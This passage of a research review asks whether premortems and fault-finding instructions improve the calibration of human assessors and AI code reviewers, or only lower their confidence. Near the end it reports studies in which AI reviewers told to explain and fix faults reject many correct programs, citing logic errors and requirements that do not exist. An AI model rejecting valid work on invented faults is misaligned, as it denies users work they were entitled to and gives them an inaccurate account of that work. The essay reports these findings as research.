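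Fans who explained a plausible alternative also seem to have thought about other teams. They ranked Philadelphia higher, even when the researchers had asked them only about St. Louis or Chicago. Philadelphia did win the division, so the lower estimates for Montreal were closer to the result. But Philadelphia was already leading at the time of the study, and one season isn't enough to establish calibration.

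A premortem that lists twenty ways a model could cause harm gives twenty reasons for the same outcome, so it is not multiple explanation in Hirt and Markman's sense. To apply their method, the team would also have to explain how the model could have been in use for six months without serious harm, and then give its estimate with both explanations in mind. This differs from listing pros and cons because the team would treat each outcome in turn as having happened.

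Even then, the method only removes the effect of the explanations. In the experiments, estimates returned to roughly the control group's level, which may not be accurate. The baseball fans without an explanation task gave Montreal a 46% chance, although on average they ranked Philadelphia slightly higher. A team that starts out overconfident could still be overconfident after explaining both success and failure.

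Explaining an outcome may also sway experts less. Among the fans who explained only a Montreal win, those who knew more about baseball gave the team a lower chance (a correlation of −0.41). Hirt and Markman saw a similar difference in an experiment with two fictional high-school football teams. Experiments on students judging unfamiliar plans may therefore overstate how much a premortem would change the estimates of experienced AI evaluators.

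### When reasons are hard to find

Listing more reasons for failure doesn't always lower confidence, because people also notice how hard the reasons were to think of and may take the difficulty as a sign that few exist. In an early demonstration, people who recalled twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six, because twelve were hard to find.

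Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, looked for this effect in judgments about the past. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and most of them learned who had supposedly won. Some then listed two ways the other side could have won, while others tried to list ten. In the second of two experiments, with 79 students, those who knew the outcome but listed nothing said they would have given the winner a 58% chance beforehand. The figure was 54% for those who listed two alternatives, which was not a significant difference. It was 68%, the highest of any group, for those who tried to list ten and came up with almost nine on average.

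Sanna and Schwarz (2004) then tested forecasts, which are closer to what a premortem team makes, in *Integrating Temporal Biases*. They asked 227 psychology students about a real exam, either four weeks ahead, a few minutes before it or after they had their grades. Four weeks ahead, students who listed three things that might lead them to do poorly rated their chance of success at 6.9 on an 11-point scale, compared with 8.2 for a control group that listed nothing. A few minutes before the exam, trying to list twelve such things made students more confident, with an average rating of 8.0 compared with 7.0 for the control group.

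Sanna and Schwarz also made a rough comparison between students' predictions about studying and reports of what students had actually done. They combined answers about when students would finish studying and how long they would study into one measure, in days. Four weeks before the exam, the control group's predictions averaged 4.4, while students who reported on their actual studying just before the exam averaged 0.3. Predictions averaged 1.1 among students who had listed three reasons for doing poorly and 4.5 among those who had tried to list twelve. Predictions about studying therefore appeared to improve when students listed a few reasons for failure, but not when they tried to list many. However, the comparison was between group averages, and Sanna and Schwarz didn't test whether the drop in confidence about the exam itself made those ratings better calibrated.

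In *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) repeated the test of whether listing reasons for doing poorly in an upcoming exam reduces overconfidence and improves time predictions. They found neither effect, and they advise caution about the original conclusions until there are more replications. Limiting the number of reasons in a premortem because of the 2004 results would be unwise.

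The difficulty of thinking of many reasons may matter less in Klein's procedure, because a team can build a long list without any one person having to think of twelve. It is more likely to affect a lone assessor who has to enter twelve reasons on a form. The exercise could also mislead a group if people run out of ideas and take the silence to mean that they have covered everything.

The effect seems to depend on how people interpret the difficulty of coming up with reasons. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people tried to list either four or twelve ways that a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have gone differently. Trying for twelve made the actual result seem more inevitable, except among people who put the difficulty down to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend went the other way. Engineers who have worked on similar systems for years may be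 right to take running out of ways a system could fail as a sign of safety, but a team assessing a new kind of AI model may run out because it doesn't yet know how such models fail.

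## Whether people become better calibrated or only less confident

An assessor whose average confidence falls from 90% to 70% may have become much better at judging safety claims, a little better, or worse. Suppose a hypothetical assessor gives 90% to each of 100 safety claims, and 70 of them hold, for a Brier score of 0.25. After a premortem, the assessor might lower every estimate to 70% or sort the claims into doubtful and sound ones.

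| Confidence stated | Average confidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 100 claims | 90% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% for all 100 claims | 70% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 33% for 30 doubtful claims, of which 10 hold; 86% for 70 sound claims, of which 60 hold | 70% | 0.152 | 0.76 |

Lowering every estimate to 70% is a uniform shift. It removes the overconfidence, but the assessor still can't tell which 30 claims will fail. Sorting the claims produces a differential shift, which improves the score by more than twice as much. Average confidence falls to 70% either way, so a researcher who recorded only that average couldn't distinguish the two shifts.

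The uniform shift helps only because fewer than 80% of these claims hold. If 95 of the next 100 claims held, the same shift would worsen the score from 0.05 to 0.11.

Sorting claims correctly can make up for substantial excess pessimism. If the assessor sorted the first set of claims correctly but stated every figure 20 points too low (13% and 66%), the score would be 0.192. That is still better than the score from giving every claim 70%, even though 70% is perfectly calibrated.

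Researchers can test whether an aid such as a premortem does more than lower confidence by trying it on a task where people are underconfident, since better judgement should make them more confident there. They can also check whether confidence falls further on claims that turn out false than on those that turn out true.

### A premortem inside a calibration course

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a premortem on questions with known answers, although it was only one part of a longer course. They gave 70 Canadian intelligence analysts a commercial online course from Hubbard Decision Research, which takes three to four hours. It teaches a routine for every estimate:

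1. Make an initial estimate. If the question asks for a range, start with an extremely wide one.
2. Imagine a choice between winning $1,000 if the estimate is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to the stated confidence. Anyone who would rather spin the wheel should lower their confidence, and anyone who would rather bet on the estimate should raise it.
3. Do a premortem: assume the estimate is wrong, explain why, and revise it. Someone estimating the population of Toronto might realise that they know little about the city and widen the range.
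4. Make any adjustments suggested by the results of earlier practice tests.

The analysts took one test about a week before the course and another after it, usually within a few days. In each test, they judged whether 20 statements about which of two cities had more people were true or false, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. For another 20 questions, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. The two tests used different questions, which Kelly and Mandel matched using results from an earlier group.

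The analysts started out overconfident about the ranges and underconfident about the true-or-false statements. The researchers had expected them to be overconfident on both tasks.

| | Ranges | True-or-false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | Overconfident | Underconfident |
| Change in miscalibration | Improved (d = 1.05) | Slightly worse, not significant (d = 0.22, p = 0.076) |
| Change in bias | Less overconfident (d = 1.17) | More underconfident (d = 0.37) |

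Here d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the analysts' individual changes, so an effect of 1.05 is large. Bias is the gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, and miscalibration is the size of that gap regardless of direction.

After the course, the analysts were still overconfident about the ranges and had become more underconfident about the true-or-false statements. Kelly and Mandel's averages imply that both errors were larger than ten percentage points, but they nearly cancelled out, which left the average bias over both tasks at 1 point, down from 21. The course would have seemed highly effective if Kelly and Mandel had tested only ranges, and harmful if they had tested only statements.

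The analysts became more underconfident because their confidence fell, not because they got more statements right. They got 80% right before the course and 76% afterwards, a difference that narrowly missed significance. That drop alone would have made them less underconfident, so their confidence must have fallen by more than four percentage points.

Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had lowered the analysts' confidence rather than improved their ability to judge when they were right. The opposite results on the two tasks are good evidence for this. Kelly and Mandel also point out that improvements on one task were uncorrelated with improvements on the other (r = −0.06), whereas a general improvement in judgement should have helped with both.

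That second argument is weaker. If the course had made some analysts more cautious than others, those who lost the most confidence on one task should have lost the most on the other, but that correlation was missing too (r = −0.10). With only 20 questions per task, each analyst's measured change may have been too noisy to show either pattern.

Kelly and Mandel's measures also can't show whether confidence fell more on wrong answers than on right ones. They compared each analyst's average confidence with the share of answers that were correct, so an analyst whose confidence fell mainly on wrong answers would get the same result as one whose confidence fell by the same average amount across all answers. They have published their data, so somebody could check this for the true-or-false statements.

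The study had no control group, so some of the change could have come from taking a second test. Kelly and Mandel also didn't preregister their analyses, and estimating city populations is very different from making professional judgements. Still, a true-or-false statement with a probability attached is much more like a safety claim than a population range is, and the analysts did no better on these statements.

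### Which part of the course lowered confidence?

The premortem may have had little to do with the result, because much of the rest of the course also encouraged people to be less confident. It taught trainees that most people are overconfident at first. The tables explaining their scores had two grades of overconfidence, "slightly" and "extremely", but only one of underconfidence. The advice to start with extremely wide ranges could alone account for much of the improvement on ranges.

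Feedback is another possible explanation, since trainees took six practice tests and saw their results after each one. Other studies of feedback have had mixed results. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) found that feedback on people's performance reduced their overconfidence. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) was an exploratory study in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration.

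However, *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) found that neither kind of feedback it tested improved calibration in two larger experiments, with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose which of two cities had more people and stated their confidence, much as the Canadian analysts did. Some then learned whether each answer was right. Others also received a score for how well their confidence matched their answers and, after each block of questions, learned whether they were overconfident or underconfident overall.

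If feedback does so little on this kind of question, then the analysts' confidence more likely fell because of the warnings, the imaginary bet or the premortem. But the comparison is inexact, because the analysts were professionals taking a course that lasted several hours.

A warning can be enough. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability estimates by almost 2,000 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Most of the questions were about facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time.

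Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read about the overconfidence of earlier participants before starting the survey, while 643 others went straight to the questions. The first group spent about two minutes on the reading, which included a graph of earlier participants' calibration and an explanation that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. The officials who read it had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others.

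Friedman attributes 91% of this improvement to the officials being less certain, measured by the average distance of their estimates from 50%. That distance was 23 percentage points for those who did the reading and 28 for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure runs from 65% to 148%, but the improvement looks almost entirely like the result of a shift toward 50%. The reading gave officials no information about the questions and no way to tell which of their answers were weak.

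The shift still helped because the officials were so overconfident. Across the study, 96% of participants would have had better Brier scores if they had been less certain about every answer. Friedman found that participants could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence essentially cancelled out this knowledge. Answering 50% to every question would have given a score of 0.250, which is better than the average even for the officials who had done the reading.

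The officials in Friedman's experiment read about how overconfident people like them had been. This gave them evidence about which way to adjust and roughly how far, which a premortem doesn't provide. But Friedman surveyed each group only once, immediately after the reading, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

Friedman also cites Kelly and Mandel as finding that a course significantly improved analysts' accuracy. It did so for the ranges, which contained the right answer more often after the course, but not for the true-or-false statements.

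### A premortem-like prompt on its own

One study did test a prompt based on the premortem without the rest of a course. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, asked 241 people recruited online to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as their age, occupation and education. Ma and colleagues randomly assigned them to four groups for the main set of 20 predictions:

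- 57 people had to say, before giving their confidence, which details favoured the opposite prediction and what the most likely reason would be if their own prediction was wrong. Ma and colleagues call this "Think the Opposite" and say that Klein's premortem inspired it.
- 67 people decided how many coins, up to ten, to bet on each prediction.
- 55 people had already done an extra 20 predictions with feedback on their accuracy and confidence.
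- 62 people in a control group had no help.

People who considered the opposite made more accurate predictions than the control group and had a lower expected calibration error. This result is more favourable to the premortem than Kelly and Mandel's, and because people were randomly assigned, practice alone can't explain it.

As far as Ma and colleagues could tell, the prompt didn't simply make people less confident. They counted how often people were highly confident but wrong, and how often they had low confidence but were right. A general drop in confidence should make the first error rarer and the second more common. Neither changed significantly, although there was a trend towards less overconfidence. The group had only 57 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate shift.

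Better predictions may explain much of the improvement in calibration. If an overconfident person gets more answers right while stating the same confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks, even though the person is no better at knowing which answers are wrong. Expected calibration error doesn't measure that ability, called discrimination, and Ma and colleagues don't report a measure that does.

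Betting also made people more accurate than the control group, although it didn't significantly improve their calibration. People can therefore get better answers without imagining that they are wrong. Ma and colleagues suggest that all three methods made people think more carefully. If so, a premortem might help a hurried reviewer more than one who has already spent weeks on a safety case.

People who used the prompt found the task more mentally demanding and more complex than any other group did. They also tended to like the process less and be less satisfied with it, though Ma and colleagues describe these differences only as a trend. For a later experiment in which people made predictions with advice from an AI model, the researchers chose feedback instead of the prompt, partly because feedback didn't worsen people's experience.

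People's own impressions were a poor guide to whether the methods worked. The control group was the worst calibrated, but its members were more satisfied that their confidence was appropriate than people who had considered the opposite or received feedback. A team that finds a premortem unsettling may therefore be better calibrated than one that feels sure of its estimates, so participants' opinions about whether the exercise helped are weak evidence.

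### Less certain or more pessimistic

"Think the Opposite" prompts people to doubt their own answer, whichever it is. Someone who predicts a high income has to think of reasons for a low one, and vice versa. By contrast, a premortem on a safety claim always makes people think about failure, even if they already expect it.

If a team is 90% sure a model is safe, doubting that judgement and being more pessimistic both lower the figure. If a reviewer gives the same claim only 10%, doubt would raise the figure, while a premortem would lower it further.

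In Friedman's results, statements that officials gave a 10% chance of being true were true 32% of the time, so the officials were too sure that these statements were false. If these had been safety claims, a pessimistic adjustment from 10% to 5% would have worsened the average Brier score from about 0.27 to 0.29, while raising the estimate to 30% would have improved it to 0.22. For statements given a 90% chance, lowering the estimate to 70% would have improved the score from 0.35 to 0.26. The officials were overconfident about both groups, but lowering every estimate would have improved the score only for the 90% group.

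Friedman's study provides some support for pushing estimates in one direction. For 280 questions, Friedman randomly gave officials one of two opposite wordings. For example, some were asked whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average probabilities for the two wordings should have totaled about 100%, but they totaled 110%. Officials tended to believe whichever statement they were shown, perhaps because it is easier to think of reasons why something is true than why it is false.

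Anyone with the same tendency would give too high a probability to the claim "this model is safe" because of how it is worded. Assuming the claim is false might correct for this. But the excess in Friedman's results was only about five points per statement, which wouldn't justify a drop from 90% to 70%. The same tendency would also make people overestimate the chance that "this model will cause serious harm", so a premortem on a risk register entry could increase that error.

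### Training in forecasting tournaments

Short courses on probability have a better record than the Canadian study suggests. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that recruited thousands of people to forecast world events in a competition sponsored by the US intelligence community. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to get about an hour of training or none, and to work alone or in online teams of about 15.

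Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed almost 500,000 forecasts from three years. For each forecast, they recorded the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome he or she thought most likely, and whether that outcome happened.

| Condition | Average confidence | Forecasts that were correct | Overconfidence |
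|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In a team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In a team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training more than halved overconfidence among people who worked alone. About three fifths of the reduction came from lower confidence, which fell by a modest 1.4 points, and the rest came from a small improvement in accuracy. Unlike the Canadian analysts' course, the training warned forecasters about excessive caution as well as overconfidence.

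Forecasters in teams, by contrast, were slightly more confident than those working alone, but they were right more often by a larger margin, so they were less overconfident. For untrained forecasters, that difference in overconfidence could have been due to chance. Team members shared information and challenged each other's reasoning, which gave them grounds for being more confident. A premortem could also justify more confidence if someone's imagined failure prompted the team to run a test and the system passed.

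Moore and colleagues also found that overconfidence was concentrated in the most confident forecasts. Forecasters were certain in 7.8% of their forecasts, but only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence. Many of the worst errors occurred early on, when there was still a lot of time for things to change. Questioning only the forecasts of 100% would have helped more than lowering confidence in every forecast by a few points.

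*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training over four years. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 12% better than the control group's, depending on the year. The paper reports that training improved resolution as well as calibration, so it didn't just make people more cautious.

Part of the improvement may have come from updating forecasts more often. Trained forecasters did this in the first and third years, and people who updated more often were more accurate. In the third year, trained forecasters averaged 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 in the control group. A single premortem wouldn't give an AI team the same opportunity to revise its estimate as evidence came in.

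In the first year, Chang and colleagues tested two kinds of training. Probability training included how to use base rates and average several estimates. Scenario training was more like a premortem, because it taught forecasters to question their assumptions and imagine the worst case, but it also taught them to imagine the best case and avoid overcorrecting. Scenario training improved scores by 11% and probability training by 10%, which was not a significant difference. The experiment doesn't show whether imagining the worst case contributed to the improvement.

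Later results suggest that the training principle most like a premortem, considering "wildcards, accidents, and black swans", may not have contributed much to accuracy. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Those who said they had compared the event with a class of similar events were more accurate. Those who said they had considered wildcards were about as accurate as trained forecasters in general. Because the forecasters chose which principles to use on which questions, these correlations may partly reflect the kinds of questions involved.

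Training might also work by making people's estimates less erratic. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret Ingredients of Superforecasting* describes a later analysis that separated bias, information and noise in the tournament forecasts. Bias is a consistent tendency to set probabilities too high or too low, while noise is random variation unrelated to the outcome. All three of the project's main methods (training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together) reduced noise, but only teamwork reduced bias. The reduction in noise accounted for most of the overall improvement.

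This fits Moore and colleagues' finding that training reduced overconfidence, because noise can make people overconfident even without bias. Suppose an assessor has ten claims that each have an 80% chance of holding, and gives half of them 95% and half 65% depending on mood. The average is correct, but the assessor is too confident in the claims given 95% and not confident enough in the rest. Making the estimates more consistent would improve calibration, but lowering all ten wouldn't. Consistency would also improve discrimination if mood had been hiding real differences between claims.

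A premortem could increase this kind of noise, since its result depends on who takes part. None of the studies measured this, but an AI company could fairly easily measure it by having two separate teams hold premortems on the same safety claim and comparing their estimates.

### Better use of evidence without better probabilities

Intelligence agencies use a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to counter premature certainty. An analyst lists the possible explanations along the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation. Only the inconsistent ratings count towards the result. An explanation that four pieces of evidence strongly support and one strongly contradicts can therefore rank below an explanation with almost no support and only one mild contradiction.

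Like a premortem, the method makes people focus on why an explanation might be wrong. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested it by randomly assigning 50 British intelligence analysts to use the method, after training in it, or to work however they liked. The analysts judged which of four tribes in a fictional region a captured person belonged to. They knew how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language. Mandel and colleagues could therefore calculate the right probabilities, assuming the characteristics were independent within each tribe.

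Analysts who used the method were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for those who didn't and 33 for random guessing. The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. The method also didn't help analysts rank the four tribes correctly by likelihood, so there was no sign that it improved discrimination.

The method did make analysts much better at rating how useful each piece of evidence was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the evidence's actual usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the control group. But this didn't lead to better probabilities. Analysts who rated the evidence better were clearly more accurate in the control group, but hardly any more accurate in the group that used the method.

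Similarly, a team running a premortem might identify the most important weaknesses in a safety case, as Gallop's teams seem to have done with the torpedo, but still have no good way to turn them into a probability.

A simple arithmetic correction improved the analysts' estimates far more. The captured person had to belong to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. Their total averaged 154% in the control group and 177% among analysts using the method. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's figures by the smallest amount that made them total 100%. For example, estimates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% total 120%, so each one loses five points. The adjustment reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, 61% lower than the original error.

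Taking five points off every estimate is a uniform shift, but unlike the drop after a premortem, its size follows from the rules of probability. An AI team could make the same check by giving separate probabilities to a complete set of outcomes, such as no harm, minor harm and serious harm within six months of release. If the figures add up to 130%, the team knows they are 30 points too high in total, without having to imagine a failure.

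## Whether telling AI reviewers to look for faults improves their estimates

Researchers can test AI reviewers far more thoroughly than human teams. A company might hold a few premortems a year, but an AI model can review hundreds of pieces of work in a day and give a probability for each. For software, automated tests soon show how accurate those estimates were. The results also matter in practice. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software largely unsupervised, can replace human inspection of code. Developers may also want to cite AI-generated estimates when they argue that a model is safe. If those estimates are too high, telling the reviewer to look for faults is an easy remedy to try.

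### One hundred coding tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary review with fault-finding review in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks randomly chosen from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. A reviewer built on the same model then estimated the probability that each patch, or proposed change, was correct. The reviewer could read the files but couldn't see the test results.

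The ordinary instruction was to review the patch and estimate the probability that it was correct. The fault-finding instruction was to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and report them before giving an estimate. This is imposed pessimism but not quite a premortem, because the reviewer didn't have to assume that the patch had failed. It is closer to the instruction for Veinott's students who listed only the cons of a plan.

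In the table, the arrows run from ordinary to fault-finding review.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that were correct | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate | 73% → 61% | 77% → 62% | 61% → 47% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.37 → 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

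Telling the reviewers to look for faults improved calibration for all three models, but they remained badly overconfident. Answering 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than any of the models' scores. The fault-finding reviews also cost $0.52 each, compared with $0.23, because the reviewer took about 23 steps instead of 13.

The extra steps sometimes turned up a real fault. One patch was meant to make a book catalogue show an additional identifier, and it added the identifier to the list of fields that the software fetches. The ordinary reviewer judged this plausible and gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The fault-finding reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would leave the identifier out of the output, and gave the patch 25%. The patch failed. In another case, the fault-finding reviewer rated the possible faults it found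 as minor and gave 85% to a patch that also failed.

### Where confidence fell

Kaddour and colleagues then checked whether fault-finding had lowered confidence equally for patches that passed and patches that failed. They subtracted each patch's fault-finding estimate from its ordinary estimate and compared the average drop in the two groups.

| | Drop on passing patches | Drop on failing patches | p-value for the difference |
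|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Claude | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

GPT's confidence fell by almost the same amount for working and failing patches, so its calibration improved because its estimates were lower overall, not because it distinguished better between the two. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more for failing patches, as expected if they were finding real faults. But neither difference was statistically significant, and only 22 of Gemini's patches and 27 of Claude's had passed. If the differences are as large as they appear, a study would need roughly 270 tasks for Claude and 440 for Gemini to have an 80% chance of detecting them.

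Even if Claude's improvement is real, fault-finding may only have undone the harm of showing the reviewer a plausible patch. Kaddour and colleagues also asked each model to estimate its chance of success before anyone had attempted the task. Claude's AUROC for these early estimates was 0.64, the same as after fault-finding and higher than the 0.55 after ordinary review. GPT's early estimates also separated successes from failures slightly better than either kind of review. These differences could also be due to chance.

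For GPT, recalibration worked far better than fault-finding. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to adjust stated probabilities so that they better match the outcomes. This reduced the calibration error of the ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas the fault-finding reviews had an error of 0.30.

That 0.01 is probably too low. Kaddour and colleagues don't describe setting aside any tasks to test the curve, and fitting and scoring it on the same tasks would understate its error. If someone knew that GPT's true success rate was exactly 35% and stated that figure for 100 new tasks, the observed rate would still differ from 35% by about four points on average by chance, giving a calibration error of 0.04. A test on new tasks would therefore probably produce an error well above 0.01. The error would probably still be far below 0.30, because the curve has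 only two adjustable numbers and most of GPT's error was general overconfidence.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a study of how AI agents assess their own physical tasks, uses a sounder procedure. It fits a similar curve to four fifths of the tasks, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every task has been used for testing.

Even if the curve has been tested on new tasks, it may not suit a new model. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the relationship between confidence and outcomes changes with the underlying success rate. A curve that lowers GPT's estimates to around 35% would make a model that succeeds 70% of the time look half as reliable as it is.

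### Doubt that carries no information

The models also became less confident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates when an attempt was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%, 10 points below its actual success rate. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%.

This growing doubt had little to do with whether an attempt succeeded. Average confidence in successful attempts stayed within about five points of average confidence in failed ones. Claude lost more confidence in its successes (46 points) than in its failures (38 points). Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 over the same period.

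Yet calibration improved. Halfway through, Claude's calibration error was 0.19, lower than its 0.24 with fault-finding, although its AUROC was only 0.52. GPT's error was also 0.19 by the last checkpoint. An overconfident model can therefore become better calibrated by losing confidence for almost any reason.

When Kaddour and colleagues instead took the lower of each model's two estimates, one from before the work and one from the ordinary review, GPT's calibration error fell to 0.32, nearly as low as with fault-finding. Taking the higher estimate made GPT more overconfident but raised its AUROC to 0.68, the best of any method they tried. With 100 tasks, that result could be luck, but it suggests that the more pessimistic estimate isn't necessarily more informative.

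Fault-finding also seemed to reduce false agreement between models. Before the work began, all three models' estimates were on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, and they were correct in only 13% of those cases. After the fault-finding reviews, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were correct in 38% of those cases. Kaddour and colleagues see the increased disagreement as productive because it reveals real uncertainty.

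However, the comparison was between fault-finding reviews and estimates made before the work, not with ordinary reviews, so some of the change may come from seeing the patch. A uniform drop in the estimates could also have contributed. Models that give almost every patch a high probability of success will agree by default, and lowering all their estimates moves some of them below 50%. Since most patches failed, many of those new predictions of failure would be correct. Even after fault-finding, the models were wrong 62% of the time when they all agreed.

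### Other tasks and later models

Later studies have found that other models are overconfident too, but they did not repeat the comparison between ordinary and fault-finding reviews. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested five models on simulated shopping, household chores and websites. All five were overconfident, and GPT-5.1's calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Matsnev concludes that the models' confidence may help rank attempts but needs recalibration before anyone treats it as a probability.

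Some of that ranking ability may come from the number of steps in an attempt rather than from self-knowledge. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1's stated confidence predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96 when one particular method was used to average it over an attempt's steps. The step count alone gave 0.96 to 0.99, because failed attempts tended to take longer.

The agents' average success rate fell slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%, as Matsnev gave them more instructions about uncertainty. In some failed attempts, the agent had spent much of its reasoning on whether the user's request was clear and little on carrying it out. Telling the agent doing the work, rather than a separate reviewer, to look for faults might also lower its success rate.

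In data analysis, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found a supervising agent's confidence almost useless for judging whether a conclusion would hold up when other agents repeated the analysis. Its confidence correlated with the actual results at 0.34 when the data contained a real pattern and 0.18 when they didn't. Most of its scores were between 30 and 70, so it seemed to be hedging already, and more caution would not have helped it identify the weak analyses.

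Other AI judges already give probabilities that are too low. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, both more recent than the models in Kaddour's study, judged whether evidence supported scientific claims. The models could tell stronger evidence from weaker, but their probabilities were so low that answering 50% every time would have scored better. Telling them that about half the claims had support helped somewhat. Telling them to look for faults would probably have made their estimates worse if it lowered them further.

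Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, give an example of this overcorrection. They gave five models more than 1,400 short programs, half of them correct and half containing a bug, and asked whether each met its written requirements. On one set of problems, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73% when it had to explain and fix any faults. Compared with the yes-or-no instruction, the instruction to explain and fix led GPT-4o to accept four fewer buggy programs but reject 77 more correct ones.

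The effect was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose false rejections on the same problems rose from 26% to 36%. Across all the models, nearly half the false rejections were based on a logic error that didn't exist, and another 14% on a requirement that nobody had stated. The experiment can't measure calibration because the models gave verdicts rather than probabilities, but it shows that asking a model to justify and repair faults can lead it to invent them.

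A narrower search may work better. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents working on difficult academic and financial questions checked their least certain claim before submitting an answer. This improved their answers and their calibration. Unlike recalibration, the check needs no record of past outcomes and can correct a mistake before the agent submits it. But on short command-line tasks, extra checks before submission sometimes worsened performance.

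### A premortem prompt for forecasts

A premortem prompt has made little difference to AI forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 prompts against a plain request for a probability, using four models and 100 questions about topics such as elections, conflict and the economy. In the premortem prompt, the researchers asked the model to imagine that the event had definitely happened and explain why, then to imagine that it definitely hadn't and explain that, before giving a forecast.

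The prompt improved the Brier score by 0.008, which was not statistically significant. It also didn't make the models more cautious, as their forecasts averaged 15.4 points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain request. Because the prompt covers both outcomes, it resembles Hirt and Markman's multiple explanation more than Klein's premortem. A prompt to imagine only failure might well have lowered the forecasts.

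Warning the models about overconfidence had no measurable effect on accuracy, although a similar warning had helped the officials in Friedman's study. The models may have had less overconfidence to correct, because most of their forecasts were already fairly close to 50%. Asking the models how often similar events happen looked most promising, but the advantage was statistically significant only in the simpler of two analyses. Schoenegger and colleagues used models from 2024, which are now far behind the best, so newer ones may respond differently.

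### Training on the gap between prediction and outcome

Training can give a model something that a prompt can't, which is a record of when its predictions were wrong. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, developed a training method based on that record. Despite the name, the model never explains an imagined future event. The method has four steps:

1. The model attempts a task.
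2. Before it receives a grade, the same model predicts whether the attempt will succeed or fail, or says it is unsure.
3. A grader decides whether the attempt succeeded.
4. If the prediction was wrong in either direction, that attempt counts for more in training. At the default setting, it counts double.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small model with seven billion parameters. After ordinary training, 34% of the science answers that the model expected to be right were wrong. The new method reduced this share to between 21% and 25%, depending on how much extra weight it gave to failures the model had not predicted, and the model answered slightly more questions correctly. Giving extra weight to every failure reduced the share to 25%. On questions about using software tools, the new method at its default setting reduced the share from 41% to 34%, compared with 39% when every failure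 received extra weight.

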